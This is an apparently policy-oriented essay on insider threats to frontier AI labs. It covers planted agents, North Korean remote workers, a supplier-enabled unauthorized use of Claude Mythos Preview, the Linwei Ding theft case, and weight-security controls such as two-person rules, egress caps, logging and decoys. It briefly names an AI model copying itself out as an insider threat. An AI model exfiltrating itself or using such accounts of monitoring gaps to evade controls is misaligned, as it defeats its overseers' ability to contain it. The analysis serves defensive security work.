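In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By the end of that year, at least 72 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 51 per cent of OpenAI's had been there for less than a year. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees by mid-2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, so at least 94 per cent had joined within the previous three years.

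Such growth makes it harder for colleagues to notice odd behavior. The employee who reported Ana Montes in 1996 knew her opinions and connected them with what she had done one weekend. In a team where most people are new, few know how their colleagues usually behave, and people often ask for access to unfamiliar systems.

Software developers often need access to sensitive data and systems, and often get it on their first day, according to Conant and Tilley (2025) in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*. They also warn that AI companies in a rush to hire may screen applicants less carefully. Both work for Okta, which sells login and identity management software and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

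New hires may not have access to the weights on their first day. If a company lets only a small group read them, an agent has to get hired and then join that group, which could take a year or never happen. The wait could still be short if an intelligence service recruited someone who already had the right degree and experience. The CIA took two and a half years to call Glenn Shriver in for final processing. An AI company that kept engineers waiting that long would lose most of them to its rivals.

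Finding a suitable recruit is harder for an intelligence service when the target is a frontier AI company rather than a government agency. Shriver twice failed the exam for the diplomatic service, and a frontier company has far more strong engineers to choose from than places. An intelligence service can pay for a recruit's degree, but it can't make the recruit one of the best applicants. However, the engineers who keep the computers running may have wider access to the weights than well-known researchers do, so a company needs to vet staff by access rather than prominence.

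AI companies do not publish figures on how long their staff stay, so outsiders cannot calculate how many years of access a typical agent would get. People do move between rival companies, and California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. An AI engineer who resigns after two years may soon have access to a competitor's secrets, while an intelligence officer who does so usually loses access to secrets for good. A planted agent could use a job at one AI company as a reference for the next, which should not treat that job as proof of vetting unless it knows what the previous employer checked.

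Intelligence agencies also hide who works for them, whereas AI researchers publish under their own names and speak at conferences, so a foreign service can often work out who knows what without having anyone inside the firm. This is a reason to expect foreign services to approach existing employees more often than they plant new ones, as they seem to have done with most of the Americans they recruited.

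High pay could weaken an intelligence service's hold on an agent. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at frontier companies, cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion in October 2025, which works out to an average of about $11 million each. Chinese intelligence officers paid Shriver $70,000. A student who agreed to spy for a similar sum might, after a few years at an AI company, have far more to lose by spying than the service could pay. The service could still threaten to expose the agent or harm their relatives, and money would make no difference to someone like Montes, who spied out of conviction.

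### If a stolen model is soon overtaken

Planting an agent can take years, while a frontier model may lead for only a few months. An intelligence service that steals a model gains only its advantage over what the service could have had anyway, such as a free model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose the best free models trail the best closed ones by six months. A service that recruits a student today to steal one model in 2032 would then wait six years for a six-month lead.

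Planting an agent takes long enough that a service has good reason not to begin now, but a company has little reason to assume that nobody began earlier, because most of the wait comes before the model exists. A service that recruited a student in 2019 and had an engineer in place by 2026 would not need another seven years to take the next model, only the time the agent took to copy it.

The lead over free models may also be longer than it looks from outside, because the public can compare only the models that companies release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and dangerous models are probably the ones companies use only internally. Some have no trained refusals, and researchers have deliberately trained others to show how much harm a model could do. A spy with access to those could steal a model further ahead of the free ones than any that customers can use. Nevo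 pointed out that a model capable enough to help someone cause serious harm is still capable enough after a better one appears.

An agent who stays can also take more than one model. Suppose an agent has access for three years, the company finishes an important model every four months, and the agent tries to copy all nine. Let p be the chance that security staff catch the agent on any one attempt, independently of the others, and suppose that a failed attempt yields nothing and ends the agent's career. With n models to copy, the average number that get out is:

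(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p

If p, the chance of noticing each copy, is 20 per cent, the service gets about 3.5 models on average and has a 13 per cent chance of getting all nine. If p is 5 per cent, it gets about seven. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a modest chance of noticing each copy is worth having. At 20 per cent, an agent who copies once still has an 80 per cent chance of escaping, but one who keeps copying will probably be caught. The service may therefore save its agent for a single model that it values highly, so how long that model stays ahead matters again.

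An agent who is after training methods doesn't have to take that risk, because an agent can learn those by doing the job. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, which it calls algorithmic insights. It cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a developer with all of that progress would need an eighth of the computing power to get the same performance as a developer with none of it.

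A spy could not deliver that whole advantage, because researchers published many of those improvements. The improvements kept secret could still be worth more than a copy of the weights, since a method can improve every later model that a rival trains. They may also be easier to steal than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can stay on central servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted rated human spying and other non-technical leaks as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

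The best reply to the claim that planting is too slow is that an agent who understands how a company trains its models can become more valuable as they gain seniority.

### Other ways to get the same thing

A foreign intelligence service would compare planting an agent with easier methods, most obviously hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates security at frontier companies as roughly SL3, too low to stop a well-equipped state. It also cites reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. If the SL3 rating, which is one writer's judgement, is right, a state with good hackers may not need an agent inside. But as companies improve their computer security, someone who already has permission to access the weights becomes more useful.

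A rival developer can use distillation to imitate a stronger model without having anyone inside the company that built it. The rival sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model does not contain the stronger model's weights, and it may lack abilities that the questions did not bring out. The company can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Distillation also does not work on models that the company keeps to itself, because the rival cannot question them.

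A rival can also hire the people who know the methods. This is usually legal so long as they bring no documents and disclose no trade secrets, and the new employer can openly ask them to rebuild something similar. Their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about employees who let sensitive details slip in casual conversations or conference talks, where a competitor only has to listen.

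Existing staff can also steal secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, had worked there for years before he began copying files. An intelligence service that recruits such a person, or buys from one, doesn't have to wait for them to gain access and knows what they can reach, but they may report the approach.

Planting is therefore unlikely to be the main way a state gets AI secrets. Its advantage is that someone the service knew before they took the job has continued access to things that customers and former employees can't see. A service can also try to plant several candidates with little effort while it uses the other methods, and it loses little if most candidates fail.

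### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has already placed many people in private companies. Its government sends out skilled IT workers who use false or borrowed identities to get remote jobs, and it takes much of what they earn. Like planted agents, they work for the state before they apply, but most are after a salary. Many live in North Korea, China or Russia, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which warns that they may also steal data and cryptocurrency.

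The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the income from these schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), a group of 11 countries that monitors sanctions on North Korea estimated that a worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month. These estimates imply between about 2,900 and 19,000 people working all year.

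Okta's researchers followed more than 130 identities they attributed to the scheme. By mid-2025 the people behind them had attended over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies, or about 50 for each identity. At most a tenth led to another interview, though Conant and Tilley are less sure what happened after the first round. About half of the organisations were outside the technology industry, and 27 per cent were outside the United States.

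From mid-2023, people working for a foreign state interviewed markedly more often at AI companies and at businesses adding AI to their products. Conant and Tilley think this was mostly because AI companies were hiring more engineers, not because the workers were after AI secrets in particular. Even so, an employer that receives such applications every month can't assume that almost none of its applicants are planted, at least for remote jobs.

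The best evidence that the aim is money is how managers treat the workers. When the United States imposed sanctions in October 2026, the Treasury named the head of a team in Russia whose job was to make sure the workers met their earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). An intelligence service that wanted secrets would care more about where its people worked than how much they earned.

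Researchers disagree about how sharply to separate North Korean IT workers' paid work from theft. 38 North criticises the sanctions monitors for treating the workers as an extension of North Korea's hacking units, which it thinks hides the scheme's financial motives. But it also credits the monitors with documenting IT workers who took part in cryptocurrency thefts. In the clearest example, from 2024, probable IT workers took about $62.5 million from the online game Munchables and then struggled to move the money, because they had developers' skills but were worse at laundering than state hackers.

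A worker placed at a firm to earn a salary can end up with valuable access. Conant and Tilley see early signs that North Korean units that carry out spying and extortion are using access these workers obtained. A government that places thousands of people in private firms to earn money can decide later which of them to use as spies.

American prosecutors have brought a long series of cases:

- In May 2024 they charged five people, including an Arizona woman and a Ukrainian man, in schemes that reached more than 300 US companies, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024).
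- In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions across 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. At least one US government contractor was among the employers affected, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025).
- In October 2026 they announced charges against 14 people (Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Prosecutors say two Americans among them helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. In September agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and taken 187 laptops and other devices, as Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*.

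Most of the people American courts have imprisoned in these cases are helpers who supplied identities or kept company laptops at home. The workers are usually beyond the courts' reach, so a prosecution can close one route without removing the people who used it.

John Kurrle's case came closest to military AI. Kurrle, a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after letting others use his identity and clearance to apply for jobs. Kapko (2026) reports in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* that the people using his identity made at least 88 applications in 2025 and received nine offers. Kurrle does not dispute that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he did not know of the connection at the time.

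One of the offers came from a California company working on a generative AI project for part of the US military. During a video call to check that the new employee was eligible to work, staff noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. The company ended the employment before the person had done any of the military work, losing about $2,200 in onboarding pay. The longest job held in Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks. Kurrle had passed a government investigation, but this did not protect employers from someone else working in his name.

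The California company caught the impostor by comparing a face with a record. The FBI says employers can also watch for a new hire who refuses video meetings, or for signs that several people share one account. It had earlier advised them to do as much of the hiring and onboarding as possible in person. The bureau has since warned that North Korean workers pay other people to appear for them, so the employer has to check again later that the person doing the work is the person it hired.

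These checks would do little against the agents who did the most damage to governments. Gabriele Gast, for example, came to work every day under her own name and had a real doctorate. An AI company that confirms the identity of people with access to the weights and requires them to work on site should be able to keep out most applicants like the North Korean ones. Those measures would not reveal that an engineer with a genuine passport has a hidden relationship with a foreign service.

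### Who vets a supplier's staff

Remote workers often arrive through another company. The FBI describes contract IT work as a common way for North Koreans to get jobs, and Kapko writes that they concentrate on contractors because those firms are easier to get into. An AI company has several kinds of supplier whose staff can get close to its models. In the table, "labelling firm" means a company that pays people to write or grade training examples.

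| Supplier | What its staff may be able to reach | Who ordinarily vets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Systems that store the weights and run the model | The provider |
| Data-centre operator | The building and the machines | The operator or its subcontractors |
| Evaluator | The model's answers, sometimes before release | The evaluator |
| Labelling firm | Answers and training examples | The firm, or an agency that finds the labellers |

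The AI company vets none of these people unless its contracts provide for it. It can require a supplier to run certain checks, but it then depends on the supplier, and perhaps on a subcontractor it has never heard of, to run them properly. Little is publicly known about how carefully suppliers to the leading AI companies vet their staff.

The cloud providers matter most for weights. Anthropic has made large commitments to buy computing capacity from Amazon, from SpaceX, and from Google together with the chipmaker Broadcom, according to figures compiled by the investment firm InterCapital. Google also develops competing models. Encryption and access rules can keep a provider's employees from seeing a customer's files, but some employees have to maintain the systems that enforce those rules. If one of them were a planted agent, the AI company's own hiring checks would not have screened that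 person.

Labellers and evaluators ordinarily only need to use a model, so there is no reason to give them access to the weights. They could still reveal what an unreleased model can do. Evaluators may also work with versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because they need to find out how dangerous the model would be without that training. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October securities filing, that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company. There are good safety reasons for outsiders to examine a company's models closely. The company should vet them as it would employees with the same access, but the vetting should not give it a way to exclude evaluators who might be critical.

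A supplier with many customers is an especially attractive place to plant someone. Conant and Tilley warn that IT service companies place staff inside several clients at once, so one bad hire can affect all of them. An agent at a firm that evaluates models for three AI companies might learn about all three without passing any of their interviews. Conant and Tilley recommend that companies treat a supplier's staff as possible insiders, require identity checks and monitoring like those for employees, and give suppliers only the access they need.

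The US government itself investigates any contractor's employee who needs classified information, so an agency does not have to rely on the contractor's judgment of its own staff.

Government contractors still pose a risk. In November 2026 Abraham Lemma pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). He had worked as an IT contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. His case shows how one contractor can get inside several organisations that guard their secrets closely, though his plea does not establish that he was a planted agent.

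### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026 outsiders used a supplier's access to reach an Anthropic model that the company had decided was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to a limited number of companies, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to attack software. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which first reported the access two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

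One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's login details. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported these claims. Fortune (2026) describes that person's position as only part of how the group got in. The group kept using the model regularly, though its own source said not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

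Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that supplier or affected its own core systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later called the incident a breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than the company's statement. It is unclear from Anthropic's statement whether the company had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it.

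The original reporting describes people using the model and doesn't suggest that anyone copied the weights. The group could send Mythos Preview questions and read its answers while the login worked. Anthropic could stop that by closing the account, but that would not have stopped anyone from running a stolen copy of the weights.

No one has reported a link to a foreign government. The forum member apparently had a legitimate job with the contractor and shared the access that came with it, so they were closer to a volunteer than to a planted agent. Better vetting might not have found anything wrong with that person beforehand. Tying each login to one person and one approved device, and promptly checking unusual use, would have had a better chance of stopping the group, whether the employee was careless, curious or working for a state.

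## Limiting and watching staff who can reach the weights

A company vets staff to judge whom it can trust. It can also limit what any one employee can do with the weights and record what each one does. These safeguards work the same way whether the employee is a planted agent, a volunteer or someone recruited in place, and they also hinder a hacker who has stolen an employee's login.

The most detailed public designs are in RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. RAND lists the measures it would expect at each security level. The SL5 draft describes "weight enclaves", sealed parts of a company's network that would hold its most sensitive models.

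### Fewer copies and fewer people

The first step is to gather all copies of the weights on a few systems that the company monitors. Guarding one copy well achieves little if another is on a less secure machine. RAND puts this step at SL2, which is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Most of the measures against insiders begin at SL3.

| Level | Some of the measures that limit or watch staff |
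|---|---|
| SL2 | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access; software that makes copying harder; several people to approve sensitive actions; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | A hardware limit on outgoing data; logs protected by hardware; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

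A company can cut the number of people with access to the weights without stopping their work, because few of them need to read the weights directly. At SL3, staff work through a program that sends their request to the model and returns only the result. The program should be short and simple so the security team can check all of it.

A weight enclave takes this further. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, each enclave occupies a single site and has no internet connection. It runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run new code inside it. Training and any research that needs direct access to the weights happen there. Other research happens on a wider internal network, also cut off from the internet. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure rooms at all times, and anyone without the highest staff clearance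 needs an escort.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access. Some said a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better software would narrow the dispute by reducing the number of people who need direct access.

Suppose 400 staff can reach the weights and two of them are planted agents. The company then reduces the number of staff with access to 40. If it chooses those 40 at random from the original 400, they will include 40 × 2/400 = 0.2 planted agents on average, and there is an 81 per cent chance that they include neither agent.

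But an intelligence service that wants the weights would choose a recruit who could plausibly get one of these posts, and the recruit would apply. If both agents succeed, they hold two of the 40 posts, and the company has removed access only from honest people. The expected number of agents in the 40 posts is therefore between 0.2 and 2, depending on how hard the posts are to get and how much the company knows about the people who want them.

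The cut is useful even in the worst case, because it makes the agents wait longer and leaves the company with 40 people to examine closely instead of 400. One in 20 of them would be an agent, so someone flagged by the imperfect check described earlier would have a 17 per cent chance of being one, compared with 2 per cent for a flagged applicant.

### Two people for each operation

Under the two-person rule, no employee can carry out a sensitive operation alone. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people to be a custodian, a member of the most closely vetted group. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither part works without the other.

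A pair chosen at random from 400 staff has a 1 in 79,800 chance of consisting of the two planted agents, since there are 400 × 399/2 = 79,800 possible pairs. About 1 pair in 100 includes at least one agent, but nearly all of those pairs also include an honest person who could stop the theft.

When two people must approve an operation, whether the honest one stops a spy depends on how carefully they check. Someone who approves every request from a busy colleague adds little protection. The second person needs to understand what the operation is for, have time to examine it, and be able to refuse without annoying a manager who is waiting for the result.

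People usually work with their own team, so real pairs are not random either. The US government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A company could go further and have a computer pick the second person from everyone qualified to judge the request.

Cutting access makes the two-person rule somewhat weaker if both agents get into the smaller group:

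| | 400 with access | 40, chosen at random | 40, both agents succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted agents with access | 2 | 0.2 on average | 2 |
| Chance that a random pair are both planted | 1 in 79,800 | 1 in 79,800 | 1 in 780 |

Even 1 in 780 is a small chance, so the two measures still work well together. A company has more reason to worry about honest partners who don't pay attention than about two agents being paired by chance.

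### A cap on outgoing data

Because the weights are so large, a company can use a simple physical defence: limiting the rate at which data can leave the place where it keeps them, so that copying the file would take too long to be useful. The time needed is the size of the file divided by that rate.

In a hypothetical example, the weights take up 4 terabytes and the enclave lets out at most 20 gigabytes a day. Even a thief who could use the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights, and by then a model with a six-month lead would have lost it. The cap would still allow a great deal of ordinary work, since 20 gigabytes is more than three billion words of plain text. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it would hold even if nobody noticed the attempted theft.

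The cap works only if the weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave the enclave, so it suits a model used only inside the company better than one that answers millions of customers. The SL5 draft suggests keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only the final results. Anything larger would have to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

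RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic has since installed an early version. This suggests a company can operate some kind of cap and still serve customers, but it doesn't show how much protection the cap gives.

### Logs, alarms and decoys

Logging means recording who did what on a system and when. From SL3, RAND expects people to review sensitive operations on the weights while software looks for anomalies, such as an engineer opening files unrelated to their job. In the SL5 draft, the company monitors people more closely as their access increases and can suspend that access when warning signs appear. Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and many of the same controls would apply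 to it.

Alarms are more useful when few people have access. If software wrongly flags one honest employee in 200 each week, a company that watches 400 people will have about 100 false alarms a year. If it watches 40, it will have about ten, few enough for investigators to look into each one properly.

Decoys can produce even fewer false alarms. The company stores a file that looks valuable but nobody needs for their work, and an alert goes off when someone opens it. RAND includes decoys at SL3, along with regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. Such searches are meant to find devices like the recorder found at OpenAI.

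### Linwei Ding at Google

Google had extensive logs when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, began taking its AI secrets, but the company took about 19 months to find his first uploads. It had hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Google logged certain transfers out of its network and compared where people logged in with where they used their door badges. Google also let only some employees see its most sensitive documents, including Ding, who needed them for his job.

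He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, three years after he joined. Around June, the head of a young Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He continued the uploads until spring 2023. By then he was founding his own company in China.

The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and the U.S. Department of Justice raised the number to more than 1,000 in February 2025. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*, the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages on Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's account doesn't mention model weights, so the case is evidence about how well a company watches its documents rather than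 how well it protects weights.

Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, and an investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his Chinese companies. He resigned on 26 December.

Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. By then he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. FBI agents carried out a search on 6 January.

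The records that exposed Ding's earlier uploads were therefore available when the investigator questioned him, and a longer search that day would probably have found those uploads. The delay mattered because prosecutors say Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after the interview, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google's first inquiry had the same weakness as the 1996 inquiry into Ana Montes, since both dealt with a single incident and seem to have stopped when the employee gave a plausible answer. Google's monitoring caught only the last uploads in time to question Ding about them, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft.

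A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that no evidence at trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On the public evidence, Ding stole the secrets for commercial purposes rather than as a planted agent.

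The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to him, and Beijing objected (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

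The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the judge was right, Google's monitoring missed an amateur for well over a year, and an agent with professional help would probably be harder to notice. But a thief of weights would have to move far more data, and Google may have improved its monitoring since 2023.

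### What Anthropic has promised and what it reports

Outsiders can check little of what a company promises to do to protect its weights, or of what it says it already does. Anthropic has published a good deal about both. In October 2024 it described plans, which it called non-binding, to end standing access to weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a physical security key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that let them work without direct access to the weights, and the company would set out decoys, including fake weights.

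In May 2025 Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and a preliminary cap on outgoing data. The company said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

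That same month, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (14 May 2025) put both "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The policy called insiders "sophisticated" if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, regardless of their skill. The exclusion therefore covered the employees best placed to steal the weights. It also covered planted agents, whatever their access, because they work for a state. The controls could still stop such people, since a two-person rule doesn't depend on motive, but the company did not promise that they would.

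Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version in force from 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It designed those protections with the most dangerous insiders out of scope, so the promise does not commit it to stopping a planted agent who can reach the weights.

The July policy goes further on monitoring. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. Anthropic describes such plans as public goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

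Anthropic also recommends a much stronger standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, once AI can do or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the greatest possible access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to cover everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, because a company that slowed down for safety might leave less careful rivals in the lead. That is a reasonable argument against pausing development alone, but it is less convincing as an argument against limiting who can copy the weights, because those limits protect the company's own property whatever its rivals do.

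### The other four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends giving staff the least access they need, requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, and logging behaviour to find anomalies. It draws on member companies' publications and discussions with their security experts. But it does not identify which companies use which measures, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of what any of them has in place.

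AI companies' 2025 safety frameworks described different protections. Google DeepMind based its security recommendations on RAND's levels, with SL2 for some dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders. Meta's framework limited access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts. xAI claimed its security could stop a motivated attacker who was not working for a state, which would not cover an agent planted by one. Companies revise these documents often, so the limits may have changed.

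The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited how many staff knew about sensitive projects, kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. The Ding indictment describes company-wide monitoring at Google, but only up to early 2024.

The outside estimates mentioned earlier disagree about how much security these measures provide. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, while the timetable from Gekker and colleagues implies that they had not yet reached that level. Neither estimate is based on a published test in which someone with an employee's access tried to get the weights out. RAND recommends such tests, and a company could publish whether it had passed without revealing how its defences work.

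### What these controls cost researchers

Safeguards that slow research were the most controversial among RAND's experts, who also disagreed widely about how much these safeguards would cost. SL4 requires giving up considerably more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. In a weight enclave, a researcher can't try an idea by typing a few lines of code, because the company must first test and sign the program.

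Part of this burden falls on safety research. Studying how a model works internally usually requires direct access to the weights, so researchers trying to find out whether a model is dangerous would face some of the strictest limits. The SL5 draft reduces the burden by letting staff work more freely outside the enclaves on models that need less protection.

The two-person rule takes up skilled people's time. If staff make 30 requests a day and each takes a colleague ten minutes to check, the company loses five hours of work daily. Approving requests in seconds would save that time but lose most of the protection. A better way to save time is software that lets researchers do routine work without asking for access, since the second person then has fewer requests to check.

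### Trust and whistleblowing

Monitoring employees' behaviour is more intrusive than recording operations on the weights. The government guidance in the SL5 draft notes that some insider crimes follow long-running grievances or conflicts with colleagues, and recommends that security teams see personnel records. It also warns that this could raise serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers.

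Such records are more useful against volunteers than against planted agents like Montes, whose appraisals were excellent. Most unhappy employees steal nothing, and people who think a complaint about their manager will end up in a security file may stop complaining. They may also become less willing to report strange approaches from foreign contacts, which the company badly needs to know about. Occasional tests of employees' integrity, one of RAND's SL4 measures, carry a similar risk if staff see them as traps. A company worried mainly about planted agents should therefore put most of its effort into monitoring the weights.

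The people who run the monitoring need watching too. They can see what others are working on, which would make their jobs attractive to an intelligence service. RAND's hardware protection for logs makes it harder for anyone, including an administrator, to alter them. A company can also log every search of an employee's activity and have someone outside the security team review those searches.

Whistleblowers are at particular risk because their behaviour can look like theft. An employee who believes the company is hiding a serious risk may open unfamiliar documents, keep copies and contact someone outside. Monitoring software can't detect the motive for these actions. Managers who want to avoid embarrassment could also use the insider-threat programme to find out who spoke to a regulator.

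Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has barred large frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and has required an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic updated its own policy against retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. It says the update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy. But a reporting channel is anonymous only if the people reading the logs can't see who used it, so a company that wants to log everything in AI development needs to keep these reports out of the security team's reach.

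Protecting whistleblowers need not weaken the controls on weights. Someone reporting a danger might need a test result, an internal message or a safety report, but would hardly ever need a copy of the model. A regulator that wants to examine the model can ask the company for supervised access. A company can therefore strictly limit who copies weights while being much more cautious about searching its employees' messages.
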